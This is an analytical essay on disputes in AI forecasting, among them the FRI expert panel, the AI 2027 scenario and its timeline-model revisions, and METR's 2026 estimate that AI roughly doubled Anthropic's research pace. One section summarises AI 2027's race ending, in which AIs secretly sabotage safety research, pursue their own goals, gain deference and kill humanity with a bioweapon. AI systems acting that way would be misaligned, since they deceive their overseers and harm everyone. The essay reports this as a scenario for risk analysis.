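The scenarios behind these forecasts were already controversial when the institute published its first results in November 2025. Critics objected that the slow scenario assumes a great deal of progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and it can make a three-minute song as good as a major record label's. Household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, with occasional help. The survey offered no slower scenario, so someone who expected AI to stall had to choose this one. Critics also feared that calling it slow would lead panelists to treat such advances as the least that could happen.

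One of the paper's authors replied in a personal capacity that the survey question is which scenario matches best overall, so the slow scenario also covers worlds with less progress than it describes. Panelists had been told that some capabilities might advance faster than others. The author added that each extra scenario makes a survey more tiring, that other questions cover the full range of outcomes, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened.

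The reply is a fair defence of the question but a weaker one of the summary. Murphy and colleagues describe slow progress as a plateau "at close-to-current levels", which is hard to reconcile with the robots in that scenario. The programming part looks less demanding now than it did to critics in 2025, because by May 2026 METR had measured an 80% success rate on software tasks of about three hours. The risk forecasts seem to use the same scenarios. If so, the slow-progress figures are not a baseline for a world where AI stops improving, and the difference between the slow and rapid figures covers only part of the risk that panelists would attribute to further progress.

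### A share of votes reported as a probability

Another dispute led to a correction. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. But the experts had forecast what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. Such a predicted vote share can differ a lot from the probability of the scenario.

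Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, she expects 10% to say that it has. She therefore expects a vote of 18% (0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 10%), almost twice her probability. Under the same assumptions, an answer of 23% corresponds to a probability of about 16%.

The institute accepted the criticism and corrected the paper and its online announcement, which now say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers defended the question itself. They argued that people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but the institute can count panelists' votes and pay for accurate predictions of them. They also argued that asking about other panelists helps with stubborn people, who might call progress rapid whatever happened but could still predict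 what their colleagues would say. They thought the error had little effect on the paper's five main findings, each of which had other support.

These are good reasons to ask about votes, but the correction can't recover what respondents had in mind. At least one superforecaster said he had misread the question and given his own probability, and others probably did the same. Asking each panelist for both a probability and a predicted vote would have avoided the problem.

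Calculating a single figure for the risk of AI catastrophe from the panel requires those probabilities. If the 23% and 28% were the chances of rapid and slow progress, the chance of moderate progress would be 49%. The overall risk by 2100 would then be between about 4% and 8%, depending on whether moderate progress is nearly as safe as slow progress or nearly as dangerous as rapid progress. Using 16% for rapid progress instead of 23% would lower the bottom of the range only from 3.8% to 3.3%, so the mistake matters little here. The calculation is rough because it mixes medians with averages and combines surveys almost a year apart. But the whole range is below the 12% that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament, which suggests that the panel's broader mix of experts is less worried than that small group was.

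### What "bullish" meant

The company through which the institute recruits its superforecasters made a later complaint. On 23 February 2026, the institute published the results of Wave 5, including forecasts of when AI will beat a superforecaster baseline on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting accuracy. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. In its blog post, the institute called superforecasters "the most bullish group" on automated forecasting.

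Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects to that word. It quotes the institute's full report, in which many forecasters doubt that the milestone would mean much. They point out that the baseline dates from 2024 and that many questions concern weather, sport or finance, where access to large amounts of data helps AI. Developers also enter many systems, so one could eventually pass by luck. Good Judgment says superforecasters were among those who raised these concerns most explicitly. A superforecaster could therefore give an early date because she thinks the test is easy to pass, without expecting AI to forecast better than she does.

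Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial reason to play down the chance that AI will replace them. It doesn't dispute the dates, and the blog post mentioned that the milestone's significance was debated. The institute doesn't appear to have replied publicly. The institute's word was accurate about when superforecasters expect AI to pass the test, but people who read only the blog post would probably have taken it as a judgment about AI's forecasting ability, which many of the same superforecasters had explicitly declined to make.

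## The AI 2027 scenario and its revisions to August 2026

While the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel mostly give numbers, the AI Futures Project presented its expectations as a story, which attracted many readers and some serious misreadings. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows AI development from mid-2025 to 2030, when AIs kill almost everyone, and includes an alternative ending in which people survive.

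Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, he published a shorter scenario called "What 2026 Looks Like". The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote *AI 2027* to make it more engaging. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he writes that Kokotajlo got most things right in the 2021 scenario, though a predicted rise in AI propaganda never came.

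### A story told month by month

The story begins with clumsy AI assistants that few people use. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, which builds AI mainly to speed up AI research. By early 2026, OpenBrain's models make its algorithmic progress 50% faster, and in mid-2026 China starts to nationalise its own AI research. From January 2027 the story goes month by month. OpenBrain comes close to automating all its programming, and China steals OpenBrain's model. Over about a year, AIs improve one another until they far exceed the best humans at every mental task.

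The AIs also begin to pursue their own goals. OpenBrain's staff see signs that the AIs are sabotaging safety research, and someone resigns and leaks a memo to the New York Times. With China only a few months behind, a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down.

In the race ending, the company carries on. The AIs build successors that share their goals, people hand them more and more decisions, and in 2028 robots start building robots on a large scale. The United States and China make a deal to run their AIs on shared terms, without knowing that both countries' AIs are misaligned. By 2030 the AIs can survive without people, and they release a biological weapon. Lifland told AXRP that the weapon is only one possible mechanism. He thinks the outcome would happen one way or another once everyone defers to misaligned AIs.

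In the slowdown ending, the company takes a few extra months and switches to a safer way of building AI. This works, although nobody can be confident of that at the time. Even successful alignment leads to a strange society, which Alexander calls "technofeudalism" because fewer than a hundred tech oligarchs and American officials would hold most of the power.

The authors wrote the race ending first and consider it the more likely of the two. They added the second ending partly because they feared that a single ending would make them look too confident. They also tried to write a good ending that would still work if making AI safe took much longer than a few months, but Lifland says every version needed implausible assumptions about how countries would behave.

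In the race ending, Kokotajlo and colleagues were trying to describe what they thought would happen. Unlike the worst cases in Britain's risk register, it is therefore not a planning assumption.

### Why they told one concrete story

Lifland's main reason for writing a detailed scenario was that people who warned of an AI takeover rarely described how one would happen. A detailed story gives critics something specific to reject, and more people will finish it than an abstract argument. *AI 2027* adds in its introduction that writing out the whole sequence made the team notice questions they had missed, and that concrete predictions let others check years later who was right. Lifland and his coauthors wrote the story one period at a time, then scrapped it and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a scenario as a game, and on comments from more than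 100 people.

A realistic story has to include some unlikely events. Lifland imagines a kind of upheaval that has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always chose the likelier option would never include one, even though the chance of at least one over two years is 52% (1 − 0.97²⁴). Lifland thinks the team probably included too few surprises. But each surprise is unlikely on its own, so critics can call it far-fetched.

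### What chance the authors gave 2027

When the team started writing, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027. By publication it had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. But 2027 was still Kokotajlo's mode, the year he thought most likely, and the rest of the team thought it was one of the most likely. Alexander said at the launch that they had kept the date for that reason and "because it would be annoying to change". Lifland says moving the story by a year would have been a lot of work.

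Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was about a 20% chance of events moving at least as fast. A revised version of the team's timeline model gave a somewhat higher figure, a 25–40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. In the story, AI takes a year to go from nearly automating programming to surpassing everyone, but the team thought this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower.

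All of this was public, but the title named only one year. In November 2025 the authors explained in a note added to the top of the website that 2027 had been the single year they thought most likely (their mode) and that their medians were later.

### titotal's critique of the timeline model

Alongside the story, the team published a model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder". Such an AI would match a leading company's programming staff if every programmer were as good as the best one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies. One version extrapolates METR's time horizon to the length the team guesses a superhuman coder would need, then adjusts for AI speeding up its own development.

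The result depends heavily on whether the horizon grows exponentially, with every doubling taking the same time, or superexponentially, with each doubling quicker than the last. The table shows how long the horizon would take to grow about a thousandfold (ten doublings), and then a thousandfold again, if the next doubling took five months.

| Length of each doubling relative to the last | First ten doublings | Next ten | All later doublings together |
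|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 months | 50 months | no limit |
| 99% | 48 months | 43 months | 409 months |
| 90% | 33 months | 11 months | 6 months |

In the bottom row, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months. It then hardly matters which horizon a superhuman coder needs, because even a requirement a thousand times as long adds less than a year. With steady doublings, the same change adds more than four years. (The team's model counts growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency instead of months, but the arithmetic is the same.)

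Lifland's argument for the faster curve is that AI will eventually beat humans at tasks of every length, and an AI that can do so has an infinite horizon. He also thinks AI needs far fewer new skills to go from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks than from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks. In the original model, he gave superexponential growth a 45% probability, exponential growth 45%, and slower growth 10%.

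Within months, the forum writer titotal published a long critique of this model, objecting that it had little empirical validation, that nothing in the data supported the superexponential curve, and that the team's formula for that curve was arbitrary. titotal also criticised the team for overriding a fitted curve with its own judgment when predicting scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks.

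Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty and conceded several points. They agreed that a graph they had shared on social media did not represent a typical run of the model. They withdrew one of their arguments for superexponential growth, which relied on the gap between companies' public and internal models. They accepted that the RE-Bench forecasts fitted badly with the time-horizon forecasts and that it might be best to drop the benchmark. They also agreed they should have made clear that even the "exponential" version speeds up once AI starts helping with AI research.

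They maintained that a forecaster has to estimate important factors even without data, that their model was still the best available, and that superhuman coders by 2027 remained a serious possibility. Lifland wrote that the criticisms would not move their overall median significantly, then edited his reply to say that they might. By July 2025 he had moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033, citing corrections to the model and new evidence from METR.

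You can't forecast an unprecedented technology from data alone, and titotal's objections don't show that 2027 was impossible. But a model whose result depends on an intuitive choice of curve adds little independent support to the intuition. Lifland told AXRP that the timeline forecasts mainly explained the team's reasoning and had little effect on the dates in the story. Readers who thought the team had derived 2027 from the model therefore overestimated its role.

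### The new model of December 2025

On the last day of 2025, the AI Futures Project released a replacement model, which it describes in *AI Futures Model* (2025). With Lifland's estimates, the new model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031. The old model had predicted one in January 2027 if horizons grew superexponentially, or in September 2028 if exponentially. The project breaks down the five-year difference from January 2027 roughly as follows.

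| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI in research before full automation | 2 years |
| Slower expected growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Including the computing power needed for experiments | 1 year |
| Revised estimates, mostly of time-horizon growth | 1 year |

Only 0.6 years of this, all within the last row, came directly from METR's measurements being lower than expected. Most of the rest came from repairing or rethinking the model. In the old version, the forecasters had assumed without noticing that research never gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. That version also had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before AI could do all the programming.

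Lifland and Kokotajlo said in their reply to titotal that those intermediate speed-ups seemed reasonable, and that they hadn't had time to study the criticisms of them. Six months later, that part of the model accounted for the largest share of the delay.

Lifland's own forecast moved less than the model's because he had never fully trusted the old model. In April 2025 the old model's median for a superhuman coder was December 2028, and he had said 2030 to allow for mistakes he hadn't found. Kokotajlo relied more on the new model. He wrote that it clashed with his intuition that full coding automation was less than five years away, and that his intuition was probably wrong.

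### "Leading AI expert delays timeline"

In January 2026 several newspapers reported the change. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and Inc.'s was "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027—Now He's Changing His Timeline". Inc. had the original date wrong, since even in the scenario's race ending people die in 2030.

In a correction published on 27 January, the AI Futures Project complained that some articles implied the authors had been confident about 2027. Others compared the old mode with the new model's output or Kokotajlo's new median. Several attributed the dates on the model's website to Kokotajlo, though they were based on Lifland's estimates.

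These mistakes can add years to the apparent change. The authors count a forecast of "2028" as the middle of 2028, so Kokotajlo's AGI median had moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030. The delay looks like three and a half years when measured from the old mode of 2027. Someone who also mistook Lifland's median of January 2035 for Kokotajlo's would find a delay of seven and a half years.

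The authors accepted some of the blame because they hadn't displayed their old medians or their new mode prominently, and other readers had been confused too. The website already identified whose estimates it was using, but they changed the default to Kokotajlo's. The newspapers were right about the direction of the change, since both men had come to expect AGI years later than they had when they published the story.

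The table shows their medians up to August 2026. "AGI" here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. A dash means that their posts give the figure only in a chart or not at all.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo, coding automation | Kokotajlo, AGI | Lifland, coding automation | Lifland, AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | – | 2028 | 2030 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | – | end of 2029 | – | 2033 |
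| November 2025 | – | 2030 | – | 2035 |
| January 2026 | late 2029 | December 2030 | early 2032 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | about mid-2029 | mid-2030 | about mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | – | January 2030 | – |

(The December post gives mid-2032 for Lifland's coding forecast, while the April update gives early 2032 as his starting point.)

Lifland's coding column uses two milestones. His April 2025 figure is for a superhuman coder, while his figures from the new model onward are for an Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. The Automated Coder is a somewhat lower bar, so the change should have made his date earlier. The move from 2030 to 2032 therefore understates how much later he had come to expect coding to be automated.

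All these changes, including the delay that made headlines, are small compared with the forecasters' previous shifts toward earlier dates. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was roughly 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020, and had reached 2027 by the end of 2022. Lifland's moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2032 at the end of 2024.

### How the authors graded their predictions

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the AI Futures Project compared the scenario's 2025 predictions with what happened. For each quantity, it estimated how fast events had moved relative to the scenario.

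| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| A score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, by mid-2025 | 74.5%, from a starting point of 72% |
| $18 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| A $500 billion valuation in June 2025 | Reached by October |
| Leading company 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | 0–2 months, among American companies |
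| Steady growth in computing power | Mostly on pace, but probably no training run much larger than GPT-4.5's |

Overall, progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Nearly half of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on pace, so the team averaged by category to keep those predictions from dominating the result. Counting each prediction equally instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

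The time-horizon result depends on which prediction the measurements are compared with. METR's measurements were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original model in which superhuman coders arrive in March 2027. But they were growing at only 0.66 times the pace on the graph the team had originally published, which didn't match the model's actual prediction because of an error. That seems to be the graph titotal had objected to.

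The scenario's least accurate prediction was how much AI would speed up AI research, and here too the team had revised its starting estimate. The AI Futures Project explains that it published the scenario before METR released a trial in which programmers took longer when they could use AI. It then lowered its estimate of the speedup in early 2025. This put the actual speedup far behind the prediction, even though AI had become more helpful during the year.

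The team judged most of its descriptive predictions to be on pace, but such predictions are hard to score. One reader complained that the scenario has companies updating their models "frequently" but never specifies how often. The team also called some of its descriptive predictions easy.

By August the team estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Part of the increase may come from the team's removal of some old predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmarks, where SWE-bench had been one of the clearest failures. The team also recorded new misses. China had not nationalised its AI research, and leading companies had not secured themselves against the most capable criminals. The survey used to measure public attention to AI showed no increase, which the team called its biggest predictive error.

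The authors turn a pace into a forecast by lengthening the scenario's timeline in proportion. In the scenario, the takeoff, the rapid improvement that follows automated coding, begins about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would begin after 32 months, in late 2027. At 75%, it would begin in mid-2027. The calculation assumes that real events will keep following the scenario's sequence at a constant fraction of its speed.

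The grades are respectable for forecasts about a fast-moving industry, but they cover the part of the scenario that AI 2027 treated as easiest to predict. It based 2025 and 2026 largely on extending existing trends and warned that everything afterwards was much less certain. A correct revenue figure or a failed benchmark prediction is weak evidence about whether advanced AIs will turn against people.

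### Earlier dates in April and August 2026

In April 2026 both men moved their forecasts earlier by more than a year. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes this mainly to faster progress in coding. The team switched to METR's newer set of tasks and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also decided that an Automated Coder would need an 80% time horizon of one year instead of three, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

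METR's longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours that April. By a rough calculation that assumes a 2,000-hour working year and a constant doubling time, reaching a three-year horizon takes 66 months at the old doubling time and 48 at the new one. Lowering the requirement to one year saves about six more months, so the shorter doubling time matters about three times as much as the lower requirement. Both effects should be smaller in the full model, where doublings speed up. Lifland kept his requirement and still moved his forecast about as far as Kokotajlo did, which also suggests that the METR data caused most of the change.

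The milestone stayed the same, but after seeing a new model, Kokotajlo judged that reaching it would require a shorter horizon. Such judgments are harder to check than a doubling time, since nobody has measured how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs.

Kokotajlo had partly predicted this revision. At the end of December he wrote that private information pushed him "towards somewhat shorter timelines in expectation" and that he would revisit the matter within about three months, but he kept his median where the model put it. If he expected his forecast to move earlier on average, and not just more often than not, he should have moved it then, and part of the later change was overdue. He didn't say how large a change he expected.

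In August the team made smaller changes. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives median dates for the Automated Coder of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. They differ much more about how late it might arrive. Kokotajlo gives a 90% chance that it will arrive by April 2030, while Lifland gives the same chance for arrival by October 2070.

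The authors had become dissatisfied with relying on time horizons, because nobody knows which horizon is enough or how sharply the curve bends. They added two other methods, based on companies' revenue and on coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI. In their simplest uplift model, the gain over working without AI (uplift minus 1) doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo puts current uplift at 2, the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20 and the doubling time at five months. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings (log₂ 19), or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

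How much AI helps today is uncertain. METR found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, but thinks this is too low because people who find AI most useful were less willing to take part in its study. An internal survey at Anthropic gave an average of 4, which Kokotajlo suspects is too high. The date moves to about May 2029 with a starting value of 1.2 and to about September 2027 with 4.

Kokotajlo was struck that uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave him similar dates, and this made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same person chose the uncertain numbers for all three methods and the methods share the rest of the model. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says in a footnote that its authors tried not to look at the results while choosing the numbers, but may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. Lifland had seen the results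 of the simple uplift model before he chose his numbers.

They also changed what they were forecasting. Their forecasts now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. Their earlier posts had implied that they allowed for such delays, but they had hardly thought about them, and some of them had been assuming there would be none.

| Revision | New data | New model or judgment | New definition |
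|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, later (Lifland) | METR's trial of AI coding tools | Corrections to the first model | None |
| December 2025, later | Slower growth in 80% time horizons | Less help from AI, slower growth in inputs, need for experiments | Automated Coder replaces superhuman coder |
| April 2026, earlier | New METR results, shorter doubling time | Kokotajlo's lower required horizon | None |
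| August 2026, slightly earlier | Estimates of coding uplift and revenue | Two more ways of dating the Automated Coder | Fastest feasible progress assumed |

Assuming away delays can only make a forecast earlier, so the new assumption, rather than news about AI, may explain some of the five to seven months by which Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts in August. The assumption also means that if governments slow AI down and no Automated Coder has arrived by 2030, that won't show Kokotajlo's forecast was wrong.

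## Forecasters who read the same evidence differently in 2026

Like the AI Futures Project, other forecasters revised their dates in early 2026 after Claude Opus 4.6 did better than they had expected. In November, a report on the pace of research at Anthropic led to larger revisions, and this time people who had read the same report made very different forecasts.

### Two revisions after Opus 4.6

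Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR, published predictions for 2026 on 14 January. By February she thought one of them was much too low, and she explained why in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

Cotra had predicted that the longest 50% time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The record in January was about five hours, and horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019. Continuing that trend would have given somewhat under 20 hours, but she went higher in case growth had recently sped up. After METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, she raised her year-end forecast to more than 100 hours.

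The higher starting point explains about half of this change in proportional terms. At the rate behind her January forecast of roughly one doubling every five months, 12 hours in February would become nearly 50 by December. Reaching 100 requires a doubling about every three months. Her argument for faster growth is that very long projects break into smaller jobs, so an AI that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might handle a project of any size by dividing it among copies of itself. She doubts this will fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well might take two months.

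METR's 12-hour figure was uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra found it more convincing that Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's collection that would take a person more than eight hours.

She didn't change another of her January forecasts, a 10% chance that AI would take over all AI research and development by the end of 2026. Other forecasters told her this seemed a bit high, but after Opus 4.6 it felt about right to her again. She thinks full automation also requires research judgment and creativity, and AI still seemed worse than people at both.

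*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, published by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, revises the longer-run forecast, raising the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. A footnote gives 30% for "parity", the point at which a company would do better to dismiss all its human researchers than to go back to the AI of 2020, and perhaps 26% for full automation, where dismissing them would slow the work by only about 5%. The like-for-like change is therefore from about 15% to about 26%.

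The author was most surprised by how well AI did on programming tasks that are easy and cheap to check. The author had expected the 50% horizon on these tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but now thought it was around 20 times as long. In the author's own trials, AI did three to twelve months of useful work on large software projects after an hour or two spent writing instructions. On a hard AI research task, it made progress worth a few days to a little over a week of work, because it was poor at finding good ideas and choosing between them. Most AI research at the companies is more like the research task, which helps explain why the author still thought full automation by 2028 was unlikely.

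### What METR measured inside Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's staff had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and had interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, and METR accepted no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models.

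METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, such as a programming problem with a checkable answer.

The published evidence is mostly a graph of scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025 the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. It guessed that AI itself accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025.

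METR's reasons for the 80% are mostly secret. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely state its main conclusions and reveal whether they depended on removed material. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal, and its own team disagreed about the evidence.

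Some evidence suggests that METR formed its own judgment rather than just repeating what its host, Anthropic, told it. Anthropic has set a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which it would cross by making two years of progress in one. In August it said in a public document that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR read the private version and calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

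### A steeper line or a single jump

Several readers doubted that the graph shows a doubling. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast script on recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI), Luisa Rodriguez calls the philosopher Toby Ord's objection the strongest she has seen. Anthropic's Mythos model was trained in a much larger run than its predecessors, and larger runs usually bring a one-off gain. After allowing for this, Ord finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user redrew the graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fit the points quite well.

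| How someone analyses the scores | Pace relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with all developers' models included | 1.4 |
| Ord, with a one-off jump at Mythos | 1.4 |
| dprkay, with a jump and a new slope | 1.63 |

A similar problem had come up in the spring. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports that Anthropic's own analysis of its scores found growth was 1.86 times as fast if the acceleration began with Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it began with Opus 4.6. There were so few models that moving the starting point by one release more than doubled the estimate. In May, Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, asked in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* whether AI was speeding up its own development, and thought other explanations were more plausible. By November he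 was extrapolating from Anthropic's internal data that its research would be almost completely automated by the end of 2027.

METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, in which case some of the speed-up is catching up, or its rivals may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli tested METR's result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

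Whether the report was news depends on whether Anthropic is moving 1.4 or 1.9 times as fast as before. If the figure is 1.4 and AI causes 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.3 times its old level. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher on AI risk, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so on Ord's reading he was roughly right. But Greenblatt says he was seriously wrong, and calls the report a big update towards superintelligence within one to two years.

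Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher like Greenblatt, points out in reply to Ord that the graph wasn't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic allowed it to publish. METR does say that the unpublished evidence made it take the doubling more seriously, but that evidence is in documents that almost nobody outside Anthropic can see. Readers who trust METR's judgment have good reason to prefer its figure to Ord's, but anyone who wants to check the reasoning can only redraw the graph, which fits both figures.

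### From a doubling to a superhuman researcher in 2027

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project published its largest revision since *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) first separate AI's contribution to the faster pace from other causes. If the total pace doubles and AI causes 80% of the increase, AI alone would multiply the old pace by 1.8 if the causes add, or by 1.74 (2^0.8) if they multiply, and the update uses 1.7.

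They then look for the point in *AI 2027* at which AI speeds up progress by as much. They find that reality is five months ahead, which puts the matching point in the story at about April 2027. The story has AI making algorithmic progress 50% faster by early 2026, but the match comes later because METR's 1.7-fold figure is for overall progress. Overall progress also depends on computing power, so speeding it up 1.7-fold requires a larger increase in the pace of algorithmic progress.

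Cotra works through that difference in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She had no part in METR's project and hasn't seen the uncut report. If AI doubles the pace of overall progress without making computing power grow faster, algorithms must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She widens this range to between 2 and 3 times to allow for uncertainty. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so labour must become 4 to 9 times as productive. Because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, she thinks labour may now need to be about 10 times as productive.

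Anthropic's staff gave a similar number. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in interviews and informal Slack polls, people using the company's best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Cotra finds the match surprisingly good, but it depends on the overall speed-up being twofold. If the speed-up were 1.4, the same calculation would require labour to be only about three times as productive, and the staff would be overestimating their gains fourfold. In the spring, *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up for research engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6, so either AI became far more useful within half a year or the estimates measure different things.

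Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate, based on the faster pace, when AI would reach Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

| Method | Date for the SAR |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth of AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
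| Extending staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up in software research per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| The project's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

All the authors now think that a SAR will probably arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of one arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median has moved from about 2030 to 2027. The authors also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Because of these forecasts, they call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

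The last row of the table needs some caution. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. To get the February date, the team kept only the simulated histories in which it did and looked at what came next. That is the right procedure if the model is sound and an unlikely outcome simply happened. But a result so improbable under the model is also evidence that something in the model is wrong, and the few histories that match may do so for the wrong reasons. When the team also required the histories to match its estimate of the speed-up in May, the dates moved later.

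The authors looked for the model's mistake and couldn't reach a strong conclusion. They say they published quickly because of the urgency and may have made errors, but they think it very unlikely that any would undermine their main conclusions. The simpler methods don't share all of the model's assumptions, but they all extend recent growth, and most of the data comes from Anthropic. If the company's gains since October 2025 were partly a one-off, several of the dates would be too early for the same reason.

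### Why one reader was hardly surprised

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, changed his expectations only slightly. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he points out that Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their research. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in the document it released with Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz writes that many of the November revisions "feel like people fixing their failure to update previously".

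He has a point, and it depends on what people believed beforehand. Suppose METR would report a speed-up of this size 80% of the time if it were real. The table shows how confident a forecaster should be that the speed-up is real after reading the report, given her earlier belief and how often she thinks METR would report such a speed-up by mistake. All the figures are invented except the 4%, which is the upper limit from Kokotajlo's model.

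| Belief before the report | Belief after, if METR would err 10% of the time | Belief after, if METR would err 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 25% | 63% |
| 50% | 89% | 98% |

Someone in the top row has to change her mind a great deal, by an amount that depends heavily on how much she trusts METR, while someone in the bottom row ends up confident however much she trusts METR. Filtering a model's runs, as the AI Futures Project did, amounts to assuming that METR is right.

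The complaint is less fair to people who had deliberately discounted the companies' claims. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in November and could gain from appearing to make fast progress. An outside group's agreement was new evidence for anyone who had allowed for that incentive, even though the group worked from Anthropic's data. The AI Futures Project had also made its August forecasts before Anthropic published the Opus 5.5 figure. One forecaster's record is not enough to show whether the long series of revisions in AI forecasting has been excessive.

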